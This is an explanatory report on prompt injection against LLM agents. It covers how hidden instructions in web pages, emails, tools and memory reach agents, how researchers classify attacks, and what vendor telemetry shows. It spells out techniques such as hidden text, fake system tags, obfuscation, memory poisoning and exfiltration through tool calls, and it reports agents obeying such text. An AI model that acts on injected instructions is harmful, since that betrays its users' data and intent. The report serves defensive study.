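# Real-world attacks on LLM agents, and how tactics change as agents gain tools and autonomy

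## What an LLM agent is and how it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting which words should come next. By itself, it can only produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task over several steps, calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands), an email account or a payment service. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists several kinds of agent already in use, including assistants that run code, agents that browse the open web and agents that write software in a programmer's own environment.

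Agents read a lot of text written by strangers and act on it, which exposes them to prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists more than a dozen products, including some from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Slack, in which researchers had found ways to steal data through prompt injection. It is harder to establish what real attackers do, partly because people use "attack on an AI agent" for both a suspicious sentence on a web page and an actual theft.

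### The agent loop

An LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", according to the definition Willison (2025) settled on in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. The word "agent" had long had so many meanings that Willison crowdsourced 211 definitions of it.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes how this loop works in Codex CLI, the company's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt, which often describes the agent's tools and limits), a list of the available tools, and the user's request. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends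 the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

Each new prompt in Codex normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so text that a tool returned at the second step is still in the prompt at the twentieth. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. After that many calls, most of the prompt may have come from tools, with the user's request taking up a few lines near the top.

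Many of those tools come from someone other than the agent's maker. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. When a user adds an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools, the harness adds those tools to the list it gives the model. The server can change its list while the agent is running. Codex runs its own shell in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, but the sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

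### A hidden sentence in a product page

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to compare electric kettles from three sellers and recommend one. The agent has one tool that searches the web and another that opens a page. The first prompt contains the developer's instructions, the tool list and the request. The model calls the search tool, and the harness appends the results to the prompt. The model then calls the second tool to open the first seller's page, and the harness appends the page.

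The second seller has added a sentence to its page, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the page to recommend this seller above the others. A human visitor sees only a price, a capacity and a warranty, but the page tool also returns the hidden sentence, and the harness appends all of this text to the model's input. After the third page, the model receives the full input again and writes its recommendation.

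The model may treat the sentence as part of the page's content and ignore it, or even warn the user about it. Or it may follow the sentence as an instruction and give the user a fluent comparison that ranks the second seller first, with no sign that anything went wrong.

The kettle example is invented, but Google reported in April 2026 that a sweep of the public web had found pages with instructions meant to make AI assistants promote one business over others, including an elaborate one that seemed to come from an automated marketing product. The damage can be hard to notice. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) recounts tests of two web-shopping agents in a benchmark called StakeBench, whose researchers describe cases where the shopper still gets an acceptable recommendation while a competing seller loses out.

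### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Older software has a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix can't be applied to language models, because they don't separate commands from data. They only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it.

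Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output begins, and they train models to give each part a different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep to these labels internally. They put different labels on identical passages of web text and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The classifiers still scored the messages as user text, at 76 to 88% on average across four models, while the score for tool output never passed 20%. This suggests that the labels did not govern how the models processed the text.

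Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, keeping the command fixed and varying the wording around it. The success rate was 2% when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

Agents can still resist many injected instructions. In a smaller test in the same paper, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. The researchers think training has taught the models to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text came from, so a new phrasing can still get through. They measured models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the parts of a prompt better. Still, people who run these defences talk about reducing the risk, not removing it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous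 approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not the kind of problem one "solves" before moving on.

### The same sentence with more tools behind it

The shopping agent can only search and read, so the worst the hidden sentence can do is cause it to give bad advice. Each additional tool changes what an attacker could ask the agent to do.

An agent with access to an email account can read private messages and leak them by email. It can also be attacked by anyone who knows the email address, since they can send text to the inbox it reads, whereas the seller had to wait for an agent to visit the page. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". He argues that MCP makes it easy to combine all three by accident, because users pick tools one at a time from different sources. With a shell, a planted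 instruction could have the agent delete files or install a program. With a payment service, a misled agent could order a kettle instead of only recommending one.

Memory can make an attack last longer. If the agent saves notes between sessions and records the seller's sentence as one of the user's preferences, it may favour that seller for months. The Frontier Model Forum calls this memory poisoning and points out that the agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source has disappeared.

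David C suggests judging an attack's potential harm by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This rule gives an upper limit on the harm but doesn't predict it, because it leaves out how often attacks succeed. It also explains why the same payload (the text or code that carries the attacker's instruction) can be a nuisance in one product and a serious breach in another.

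### Direct and indirect injection, jailbreaks and ordinary exploits

The first public examples of prompt injection did not involve agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would abandon a translation task if the text to translate contained an instruction to do something else. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem after SQL injection and hoped for a similar fix that would keep instructions separate from data. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. According to Rijo, the security firm Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022, under the name "command injection".

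Goodside's examples were direct injection, which the user types in. The usual victim is the developer, whose system prompt the user might extract or override. Indirect injection is placed in content that the agent reads while working, and the victim is usually the user, who has done nothing unusual. The term dates from February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) showed that invisible text on a web page could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. The paper also sketched attacks through email, search results that an attacker had pushed up the rankings, and stored memory, though few products had these features at the time. The known routes for attack have since grown in number. *LivePI* (2026), a test suite for agents, lists emails, group chats, local files, web pages, replies from online services, code repositories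 and executable programs.

Willison distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training, as when a user coaxes a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm, while prompt injection targets an application that mixes trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people confused the two, and they still do. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, published by Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, notes that two of the most widely used catalogues of AI attacks classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Google's report on its web sweep describes direct injection as a user who "jailbreaks" a chatbot. A vendor's total for "prompt injection" may therefore consist largely of people trying to get forbidden answers out of chatbots, which is poor evidence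 about attacks on agents.

Finally, an agent is also software, and it can have ordinary bugs. If someone breaks into the server behind the shopping agent's search tool and copies its customers' passwords, that is a conventional exploit. It doesn't involve the model, and a patch can fix the vulnerability. If the same intruder makes the search tool return a planted sentence, that is indirect injection, and the patch won't remove the sentence from the memory of an agent that has already saved it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool gives an attacker a way both to run malicious code and to put text in front of the model.

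### From a planted payload to actual harm

An attack can stop at several points, and a piece of evidence usually shows only that it reached one of them, so it helps to distinguish four levels of progress.

| Level | What has happened | In the kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A payload exists | The seller has put the hidden sentence in its page |
| Delivery | An agent reads it | The page tool returns the sentence and the harness appends it |
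| Compliance | The agent obeys it | The agent ranks the seller first because of the sentence |
| Harm | Someone is damaged | The shopper buys a worse kettle, or a rival loses the sale |

Most payloads on the web probably never get past the first row. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments, metadata and the technical headers sent with it. An agent whose browser tool passes on only the visible text would not receive these. A guardrail, a filter that inspects what goes into or out of a model, may remove others.

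An injection that reaches a model may still fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. These trials used the fairly crude payloads that people had actually planted. A skilled attacker targeting a particular agent could do better, as the 70% in the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggests.

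Laboratory tests often assume that the payload reaches the agent. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) inserts it directly into a tool's output, so the agent always receives it. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's target, a particular string of text, appears in the agent's instructions to a tool, and not if the agent merely repeats the string in its answer. The resulting attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It does not measure how often anyone attempts such an attack outside the laboratory.

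An agent that obeys an attacker may still do no harm if a checkpoint stops its tool calls. *LivePI* models one that receives each call the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Harm is hard to identify from a log because attackers and users want the same tools. A file edit that the user requested and one that an attacker slipped in both appear as calls to the same tool. *DefenseComposer* (2026) therefore records separately whether the attacker's exact goal came about, whether the user's task got done, and which tool calls changed something in the outside world. The kettle case is harder still, since the second seller may really have had the best kettle. To find out whether the agent obeyed the hidden sentence, someone would have to rerun the comparison without it and see whether the ranking changed. A shopper has no reason to do that, and the rival who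 lost the sale doesn't know there was anything to check.

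## How attacks on agents are classified

The instruction that Khodayari and colleagues found most often on the public web was for any AI reading the page to drop its task and return random numbers. It appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts (roughly, websites or servers). A site owner might plant it as a joke, to spoil the data of companies that copy the site, or to sabotage someone's product, and the text would be the same in each case. It counts as an attack under some published classification schemes and as a nuisance under others. Because it is so common, the choice of scheme can determine what share of web injections a study reports as malicious.

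The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) collected 44 classification schemes, with 1,488 categories in all. About half of the categories describe how an attacker builds the instruction. The rest describe other features, such as how the instruction reaches the model or what the attacker wants. Most schemes mix several of these features, so two lists of "attack types" may classify attacks in different ways.

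### Where the payload arrives and how it is hidden

Most schemes separate direct from indirect injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third route, the supply chain, where the payload is in a model's training data or in a database the agent searches for reference material.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies attacks by whether the system trusts the source. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might find the same planted instruction in two emails, one from a stranger and one from inside the company. A defence that limits what untrusted text can trigger would stop only the instruction in the stranger's email. In one case the paper documents, an attacker used invisible characters to add commands to a legitimate skill, a packaged set of instructions that a user installs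 for an agent. The agent treated the file as trusted because the user had accepted it.

That skill was also hidden, a label that researchers use in different ways. Chang and colleagues distinguish between whether a person looking at the page would see the text and whether they could understand it. An instruction in a page's code comments is invisible but readable once someone opens the code, while a string of encoded characters in the middle of the page is visible but meaningless to most people. Damianakis and Psounis treat the code comment as a matter of delivery and leave it out of their classes, but they count invisible characters that reach the model as obfuscation. Wang and colleagues use "invisible" more broadly, for any payload that escapes notice, including one that blends into a long document. By that definition, 27 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use invisible payloads, but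 this figure isn't comparable to a count of white-on-white text.

### What the attacker wants

Unit 42 is the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. The group sorts web injections along two axes. One is payload engineering, which covers how attackers hide the text on the page (zero font size, positions off the screen, scripts that assemble it after the page loads) and how they word it to get past safeguards. Unit 42 calls the wording tricks "jailbreak methods", using the term more broadly than Willison does.

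The other axis is attacker intent, which Unit 42 divides into four levels of severity. Low severity covers disruption with no lasting harm, such as making an assistant insert a recipe, deterring scrapers, or padding an answer with one repeated word. Medium severity covers attempts to bias a judgement where no money is directly at stake, as when a job applicant adds text to their website, meant for a screening system, saying they are extremely qualified. High severity covers attempts to gain financially or get a scam past a check, and critical severity covers attempts to destroy data, crash the host, or expose confidential information or a system prompt.

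These levels rate an attempt by the harm that would follow if the injection were delivered and the agent complied. Unit 42 says it rates intent because defenders have little visibility into which techniques succeed. A single line on a website telling an AI to delete its database is therefore rated critical, even though many of the agents that read it will have no database.

Google found similar destructive commands in its own sweep but considered the simple example it published unlikely to succeed. It sorts web injections into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search engine optimisation, deterrence of AI agents, data theft and destruction, and calls only the last two "malicious". But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a news summary of Google's findings, also counts search manipulation and deterrence as malicious.

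Khodayari and colleagues classify injections by objective as offensive, defensive or underspecified, and they allow one injection to have several labels. They classify requests for random numbers as "garbage injection", a kind of offensive system disruption.

### How the instruction is built

Damianakis and Psounis published a classification scheme called PIAtlas in October 2026. They hold the attacker's request fixed and consider how the attacker could change the rest of the injected text to make the model comply. They describe the model as making six decisions about any instruction: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines one class of attack. Here is how an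 attacker could change each part while still asking for random numbers.

| PIAtlas class | Part of the text that changes | A version of the random-numbers request |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Orders the model to drop its earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Wraps the order in a fake tag so that it looks like the developer's |
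| Obfuscation | Legibility | Encodes the order so that a filter misses it but the model can read it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims that the site's lawyers require it |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Tells the model that it is running in a special test mode |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbids any reply except digits |

The six classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The classes apply to stretches of text, so a whole attack often has several. Short rules settle close cases. For example, a claim of authority made through a fake system tag is structural spoofing, while the same claim in ordinary prose is social engineering. Trying to persuade a model not to refuse is also social engineering, but forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

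Damianakis and Psounis describe the number of classes in the six-decision model as a working approximation and set out conditions for adding or merging classes. Their main evidence for six is that none of the 1,488 categories in older schemes required a seventh class. However, they sorted those categories themselves, after excluding delivery, goals and the method of finding an attack from the scheme.

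Damianakis and Psounis then merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled 8,663 of them. Of these, 4,663 are templates from 13 benchmarks, and the other 4,000 come from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant. Nearly every record in both groups uses instruction manipulation. Obfuscation appears in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition entries, structural spoofing in 35% and 76%, and social engineering in 29% and 67%. They conclude that attackers who face a live defence favour methods that are underrepresented in benchmarks.

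The obfuscation result is more reliable than the social engineering result. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains almost no examples of either tactic. Without ASB, obfuscation would still appear in only about 9% of the benchmark templates, but social engineering would rise to about 52%, much closer to the competition's 67%. The comparison also relies on a single competition and describes the attacks people tried there, most of which failed.

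Damianakis and Psounis also applied the classes to 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. Each incident could be described with three or fewer classes, and all used instruction manipulation. Many depended on how the attack was delivered, such as through a hidden comment or an image link that carried data out. PIAtlas deliberately doesn't classify delivery, so anyone using it to study real attacks would have to record that separately.

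Wang and colleagues divide attacks by how the attacker produced the payload. They reviewed 37 papers published up to October 2025 and classed 23 as heuristic and 14 as optimised. Most heuristic payloads are handwritten templates (16 papers), but a few were written by another language model or use encodings and document structure. Attackers find optimised payloads by running a search. If they have access to the model's internal weights, an algorithm can calculate which changes to the text make the output they want more likely, and repeat this until the model produces that output (6 papers). Without that access, the algorithm can try many variants, keep those that come closest to producing the output, and alter them again (8 papers).

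This division matters for testing because Wang and colleagues found that most defences had been tested only against hand-written templates. It is harder to apply to a payload found on a website, since an automated search can produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. PIAtlas avoids this problem by classifying optimised strings by their surface form. Wang and colleagues also write that the threat landscape has shifted towards hijacking an agent's actions. They base this on a count of papers, which reflects what researchers chose to study.

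### The same instruction in different systems

Chang and colleagues argue that nobody can classify an injection from its text alone. Their scheme, published in November 2026, classifies the instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it. In their example, a document contains a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked it to summarise the document, but is doing its job if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

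The classification has nine dimensions, each with two categories. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the random-numbers page, assuming that a user has asked for a summary of the page and that the instruction is in the page's code.

| Dimension | Categories | The random-numbers page |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | Untrusted, if the system distrusts web pages |
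| Fragmentation | Single or multiple payloads | Single |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden | Hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | Directly readable or needs decoding | Directly readable |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Unconditional |
| Agent state modification | Leaves or changes what the agent retains | Leaves it |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | Off-topic |
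| Intended effect | Changes the choice of tools, or only the content | Only the content |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the task | Disrupts |

Of the nine labels, only fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality depend mainly on the attacker's text. Topic relation, intended effect and task completion require knowing the user's task, and the other three require facts about the system. A web scan records a page without a user or agent, so researchers can assign only the first three labels from it and have to assume the rest.

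Chang and colleagues include a dimension only if it changes what a defence has to do. With memory poisoning, for example, a defence that restricts untrusted text may work when the agent first reads a document but fail a week later, when the agent reads a rule it saved from that document as part of its own trusted notes.

They also checked nine benchmarks for gaps. The categories across all dimensions can be combined in 144 ways, and 19 of these combinations (13%) appeared in no benchmark. To see whether such differences matter, they took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used test suite, and had a model rewrite them to be conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. The agent they tested, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, had resisted all 40 originals but fell for 17.5% of the rewritten ones. They chose that model partly because of its perfect score on the originals, so the size of the increase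 may not be typical. The result still shows that an agent can resist every tested injection of one kind and fail against another kind.

### Which part of the agent fails

Security teams mostly use catalogues organised by weakness or by the attacker's actions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of risks for developers. Prompt injection is first on its 2026 list for LLM applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Sensitive information disclosure is second. Third is excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. The other seven are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which systems store text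 for searching), and improper output handling.

The ranking reflects practitioners' opinions more than recorded attacks. The software security company ReversingLabs reports that OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records for 2026, of which its classifiers could sort 6,639. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that few successful injections reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried, so the ranking isn't evidence of how common the attacks are.

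In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a separate list of the top ten risks for agents. Giskard (2025), an AI testing company, lists the entries as agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust in agents, and rogue agents. One attack can fit several entries. OWASP gives EchoLeak, an exploit that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of goal hijack, but on the list for LLM applications it would fit both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, so adding up incidents across the entries would count it more than once.

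MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is organised by tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, and techniques, which are the methods used to achieve them (MITRE, 2026). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include techniques specific to agents, such as reading an agent's configuration to discover its tools, taking credentials from that configuration, and sending stolen data out through a tool call. MITRE renamed an older technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

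Two techniques in MITRE's ATLAS have confusingly similar names. In *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, the attacker alters a harmless tool that the agent already uses, to keep influence over the agent. In *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, the victim invokes a tool that is already malicious, and the tool either injects a prompt or calls other tools.

The catalogue has grown quickly. Zenity, which sells agent security, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques added in 2025, and Vectra AI's *AI agent security*, from another security vendor, counts 29 agent-specific entries in the July 2026 release. The growth shows that people have described more ways to attack agents, but it doesn't measure how often anyone uses them.

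### Attacks that take several steps

ATLAS is the most useful of these schemes for describing a sequence. An analyst could use separate entries to record that a victim connected a poisoned tool, the tool injected a prompt, and the agent then collected passwords from its other tools and sent them out through a tool call. For attacks that persist, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes planting instructions in an agent's memory from planting them in a conversation that the agent will reread. The promptware kill chain, one of the 44 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared, goes further and is organised by attack stage.

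The nine dimensions describe what makes a drawn-out attack hard to stop, but not the order of events. In one case classified by Chang and colleagues, a document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft 365 Copilot to write the requested summary and then ask whether it had been helpful. Either answer caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory. The label "conditional" captures the delay, and "agent modifying" captures the persistence. In another case, a web page had the coding agent Devin start a server exposing its files and open a second page, which told it to put the server on the public internet. This attack is classified as having multiple payloads because the dimension counts the attacker's inputs, not the agent's steps. If one page had given all the instructions, the label would be single payload, even if Devin had performed the same actions.

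Other schemes are less useful for recording how an attack unfolds over several steps. In PIAtlas, analysts label each turn of a conversation separately, with no label for the sequence. Unit 42's categories describe the content of a page, and even its "payload splitting" refers to one command split across several elements of the same page. OWASP's agent list has entries for poisoned memory and cascading failures but no way to record that one led to the other. A study that uses only these schemes could miss a shift towards longer attacks, because its labels would look much the same before and after.

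### How one label changes the malicious share

The random-numbers page gets a different label under each scheme, and several of the labels don't bear on whether it is malicious at all.

| Scheme | Label |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Indirect injection, hand-written template |
| Damianakis and Psounis (PIAtlas) | Instruction manipulation |
| Chang and colleagues | Off-topic, content only, disrupts the task |
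| OWASP, both lists | Prompt injection; agent goal hijack |
| MITRE (ATLAS) | Prompt injection, with no agent technique because the agent calls no tool |
| Unit 42 | Irrelevant output, low severity |
| Google | Prank or deterrence, depending on the apparent motive |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Offensive, system disruption |

The last three can change a study's headline figure. Khodayari and colleagues labeled 8,469 of their 15,387 injections as garbage injection, which they treat as offensive. Adding their other offensive labels brings the offensive share to between 58% and 68%. (The share is a range because they report totals for each label, and some injections have more than one.) Moving garbage injection to a category such as pranks or deterrence would cut the offensive share of the same collection to between 10% and 13%. Counting only data theft and destructive commands, roughly what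 Google calls malicious, would leave about 170 injections, or 1%.

Much of the garbage may be defensive. It appears on 1,840 of the 2,042 hosts in the collection, and injections labelled as data protection appear on 1,795, so at least 1,593 hosts have both. Many of the owners of these sites were probably trying to make their pages useless to scrapers. Still, only 4,093 injections have the data protection label, so at most half of the garbage has it.

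Unit 42's figures would shift in the same way. Irrelevant output is the largest category in its telemetry, at 28.6%, and all of it would count as offensive under Khodayari and colleagues' labels. Unit 42 rates data destruction, at 14.2%, as critical, while Google thought that most of the injections it saw, including destructive ones, came from individual site owners running experiments or pranks. Readers can therefore learn little about the web by comparing the malicious shares in different companies' reports. A change over time within one study is more informative, if the classification rules stayed the same.

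### How researchers assign the labels

Classification usually starts with a search for suspicious phrases. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases and got 31,206 matches, about half of which were false positives, such as tutorials on prompt injection. Google, which also had trouble with false positives, searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match and whether it looked out of place on the page, and then had people review the results.

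To label objectives, Khodayari and colleagues used a computer to group injections with similar meanings, and two researchers then labelled the groups. They cross-checked 200 random samples from each researcher's share and settled disagreements by discussion. Labelling by group is practical with thousands of near-copies, but a single decision can affect a large part of the collection. The random-numbers template alone accounts for 23% of it.

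For PIAtlas, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each record and quoted the words that justified each label. Psounis's co-author Damianakis then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched with a micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Micro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds a wrong label or misses a right one. These scores are high, but they compare the model with one person, who had helped write the definitions, so they don't measure whether two independent people would agree. Matching is also easier because nearly every record involves instruction manipulation.

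Chang and colleagues combined fixed rules with a model acting as judge and compared the results with human labels on 1,049 cases. The results fully matched the human labels for fragmentation and interpretability, which are determined by the fixed rules. Topic relation was harder to classify because it depends on how broadly a topic is defined. They treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but a travel company might well treat them as the same one.

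None of these checks measures agreement on whether an injection is malicious. PIAtlas leaves out the attacker's goal, and Chang and colleagues label what an injection would do to the user's task, not why someone planted it. Two coders could give the random-numbers page the same labels and still disagree about whether its owner was attacking anyone.

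## Attack records from deployed applications and decoys

Published figures on attacks against deployed agents come mostly from two kinds of record. Companies that sell guardrails keep telemetry, or automatically collected records, on text passing through their customers' applications. Security firms and academics run honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers and log what they do. Telemetry comes from real applications, but vendors have trouble telling attacks from harmless text. Honeypots mostly avoid this problem because they have no legitimate users, but they may not look or behave much like working agents.

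### From a web page to a published percentage

Suppose the company behind the kettle-shopping agent buys a guardrail from a security vendor. The agent opens the second seller's page, and the page tool returns the page's text, including the hidden sentence. Several things must happen before that sentence counts towards a percentage in the vendor's next report.

A vendor can record only the text that passes through its guardrail. If the developer connected the guardrail only to the box where shoppers type, the vendor has no record of the page. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has broader coverage in auto mode, where a filter scans files, web pages, shell output and replies from outside tools before they enter the prompt. A vendor whose customers mainly protect chat boxes will record mainly direct injection, whatever attackers are doing elsewhere. It will also have no records from companies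 that use a rival's product, built their own filter or have none. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* concedes that customer telemetry comes from "a limited set of production environments".

Next, a classifier scores the text by how much it resembles an attack, and the guardrail flags anything above a threshold. It may flag a tutorial on prompt injection and miss an unfamiliar attack. The vendor can't count the missed attacks because they look like ordinary text in the log. Gavish explains that Google retrains its filters on invented variants of attacks it has already catalogued. This should help more against reworded attacks than against methods nobody has reported.

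If a guardrail blocks a flagged page, the injected instruction never reaches the model. The vendor then has evidence of an attempt, but nobody finds out whether the agent would have obeyed. Anthropic's filter adds a warning and passes the text on, so the agent's next tool calls could show whether it complied. However, a vendor that inspects only incoming text never receives those calls.

Someone then has to decide how many attacks the flags represent. A log can contain forty flags because forty shoppers' agents opened one seller's page, or because one person reworded a request forty times until a chatbot gave in. Counting flags therefore gives the most weight to the people who retry most, many of whom may be testers or hobbyists.

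To label the attacker's goal, an analyst needs to read the flagged text and preferably the conversation around it. But prompts contain private emails and documents, so a customer's contract may let the vendor keep only a score or a redacted excerpt, or require it to delete the text after a short time. The analyst then has to guess the goal from a fragment, and outsiders can't check the label. Honeypot researchers have fewer limits. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) published the full log of a decoy with no real users, disguising only the source addresses.

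Finally, the vendor chooses a period and a few numbers to publish. Its numbers aren't wrong just because it sells protection against the attacks it counts, but it is more likely to publicize a sharp rise than a flat trend.

### Lakera's 30-day study

Lakera, which sells a guardrail called Lakera Guard, examined attacks from a 30-day window in the last quarter of 2025 for its *Q4 2025 AI Agent Security Trends*. Nearly 60% were attempts to extract the system prompt. Attackers usually invented a situation, such as a developer reviewing the system's configuration, or hid the request in text that looked like code or settings. The next most common goal was to obtain restricted content, often by asking for it as an analysis, a summary or a piece of fiction. Other prompts had no obvious aim, and Lakera interprets them as probes to learn when a model refuses.

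Lakera calls the system prompt a blueprint for an attacker because it can list an agent's tools, and stealing it could be the first step of an attack on an agent. But the study covered chatbots as well as early agents, and chatbots without tools also have system prompts, so an attempt to steal one may not be aimed at an agent.

Lakera also found attempts that make sense only against agents. Some tried to extract confidential data from connected document stores, and others placed instructions in web pages or files that the agent had to process. The article doesn't say what share of attempts were of either type. It reports, without figures, that indirect attacks succeeded after fewer attempts than direct ones.

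For these results, Lakera combined traffic from applications that use Guard with traffic from *Gandalf: Agent Breaker*, its online game in which players try to trick simulated agents. The article mentions the game, but on the report's download page Lakera describes the data as "production attack traffic observed by Lakera Guard".

Pooling matters because a game's designers choose what its players try to do. If many levels ask players to reveal a system prompt, that goal will dominate the game's traffic whatever real attackers want. Lakera's article doesn't give the split between the two sources, so readers can't calculate the size of the effect. Suppose 90% of the game's attacks sought the system prompt. If the game supplied half of all attacks, the share among real applications would have to be 30% to produce the pooled figure of 60%. If the game supplied only a tenth, it would be about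 57%.

The finding about indirect attacks probably depends on the game even more. Counting the attempts before a success requires knowing when an attack succeeded. A game checks this automatically, but a guardrail in a customer's application often can't detect it. Lakera's explanation for the finding is that early filters work less well when an instruction arrives through outside content. That is plausible, but the result may also reflect how hard the designers made particular levels, or how practised the players were by the time they reached them.

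Lakera acknowledges that the snapshot is "narrow in scope" but says the same patterns appeared repeatedly throughout the quarter. That reasonably addresses the worry that the 30 days were unusual. It doesn't address the pooling of customers and players, because the other weeks may have contained the same mixture. Although the study is decent evidence that people who attack LLM applications often target the system prompt, the 60% figure can't be used as an estimate for attacks on deployed agents.

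### Check Point's rise in long payloads

Lakera's figures cover a single month. *AI Security Report 2026*, from the security company Check Point, tracks detections from January to May 2026, which makes it more useful for judging whether attackers are changing their methods. It found that detections of short malicious payloads stayed roughly stable, while detections of long ones rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1%.

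It isn't clear what the 1% is a share of. The report calls it a share of "everything observed", while the summary Check Point Research posted in July calls it a share of "observed prompts". The chart's axis is labeled "Median detection rate (%)", but the chart doesn't show whether this is the median across days, customers or something else.

If Check Point divided long detections by all prompts, the figure would rise whenever long prompts became a larger share of all prompts, even if the same fraction of them triggered the detector each month. If it divided by long prompts only, a larger share of long prompts would not by itself raise the figure, but an increase in their length could. If the median is taken across customers, it could also move because the set of customers changed.

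Check Point argues that long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in outside content or through agents, so the increase in them is "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat. The July summary states this more strongly, under the heading "Indirect prompt injection is on the rise."

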